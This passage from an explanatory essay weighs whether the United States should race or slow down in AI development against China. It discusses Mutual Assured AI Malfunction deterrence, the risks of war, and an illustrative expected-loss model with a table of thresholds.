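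Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would prevent anyone from getting that far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. If one country bids for AI dominance, its rivals can disable the project with anything from a secret cyberattack to missiles aimed at its data centres. They believe this deterrence already exists. Eric Schmidt, one of Hendrycks's two co-authors, opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it would benefit China. The three warn countries against seeking a monopoly on AI, but they don't object to a country being ahead, and they still want countries to compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces.

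*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres and chip factories. The threat alone might deter countries from provocative projects. A country with no interest in dominance itself could also attack out of fear of a misaligned AI.

If deterrence of this kind works, it weakens the argument from China. The United States could slow down and still threaten to sabotage a Chinese sprint, so China would gain less from racing ahead. Sabotage could even buy time. If each country set the other's project back by six months, dangerous capabilities would arrive six months later and the United States would keep its lead, provided the attacks did not start a war.

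That is a demanding condition, and deterrence might fail earlier. Washington might not learn of China's most advanced model in time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might persuade a government to take that risk again. Sabotage is too uncertain to protect a slowdown by itself, but the threat of it is serious enough to make a crash programme dangerous.

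A race could lead to war in other ways. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily measure how much AI adds to an army, so two rivals might each expect to win the same war. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

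A slowdown also risks war, because if China began to pull ahead, the United States would have the same reason to attack that China has now. The safest situation may be a modest lead that neither country considers decisive, with some way for each to see what the other is doing.

### Whether China is already racing

The danger of provoking China into a race depends on whether it is already in one. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, and think an American crash programme could persuade it to start. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world in Aschenbrenner's essays more likely. Arbel and Tokson similarly warn that each country would see the other's investment as proof of a race.

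Chinese developers would keep pursuing AGI without an American programme, since the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want AGI or superintelligence. But an American programme could also prompt China's government to put much of its budget and electricity into one project. Mateusz cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since it and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal. If an American AI programme doubled China's effort, the United States could spend a great deal of money and gain very little lead.

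### When slowing down is worth the risk

These fears can be compared on one scale, where a full catastrophe counts as a loss of 100%. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. At full speed, the United States stays first but has a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it slows down and stays first, the chance falls to 10%. If China gets there first, the expected loss is 40%.

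Let q be the chance that slowing down hands China the lead. The expected loss from slowing down is then

10% × (1 − q) + 40% × q.

This is less than 20% as long as q is below one third. More generally, slowing down is better when q is less than

(risk at full speed − risk if slower) / (loss if China is first − risk if slower).

Half of the 40% is the 20% chance of catastrophe that China would also face if it raced as recklessly as the United States. The other half comes from the remaining 80% of cases, in which China keeps control of its AI. For those cases to add 20%, that outcome must be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. The table assumes that China's risk always equals the American risk at full speed.

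| Belief | Risk at full speed | Risk if slower | How bad a controlled Chinese victory is | Slowing is better if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Chinese victory is as bad as catastrophe | 20% | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| Chinese victory is much less bad | 20% | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Slowing barely helps safety | 20% | 18% | 25% | 9% |
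| AI is fairly safe anyway | 2% | 1% | 25% | 4% |
| AI is extremely dangerous | 60% | 30% | 25% | 75% |

Whether to risk the lead by slowing down depends mostly on three beliefs: how dangerous AI is, how much extra time reduces the danger, and how bad a Chinese victory would be. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 2% should accept almost no chance of losing the lead. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's illustration, in which careful regulation cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, should slow down even with an 85% chance of losing the lead.

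People rarely say how bad they think a Chinese victory would be. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum post by an Australian who prefers American leadership, treats this as an open question and notes that leading in AI might not give the Chinese Communist Party a decisive advantage. In the Cold War, some people said "better dead than Red". Officials who felt that way about China might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, according to a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that Rendall and colleagues quote.

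The comparison so far favours racing too much because it assumes that racing guarantees victory. If China still had a 10% chance of winning, the expected loss at full speed would rise from 20% to 22%, and slowing down would be better up to a 40% chance of losing the lead, rather than 33%. War would change the result more. If a crash programme also brought a 10% chance of a war half as bad as a catastrophe, that would add about five percentage points to the original 20% loss, and slowing down would be better up to a 50% chance of losing the lead.

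The answer also depends on how long the slowdown is. Using two months of a six-month lead to slow down would probably carry a small chance of letting China overtake, while a two-year pause without an agreement would almost certainly let it overtake. With the starting values, the short slowdown is worthwhile if it halves the risk, and the long one is not. But two months might reduce the risk only from 20% to 18%, and then the slowdown would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead were below 9%.

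In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also expects a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad as catastrophe, so it builds. If it thought a Chinese superintelligence was only 40% as bad, holding back would be equivalent to an 8% risk of catastrophe, and it would wait. Inspections under an agreement could have the same effect without changing its opinion of China. If they reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, even a government that considered Chinese rule as bad as extinction would do better to hold back.
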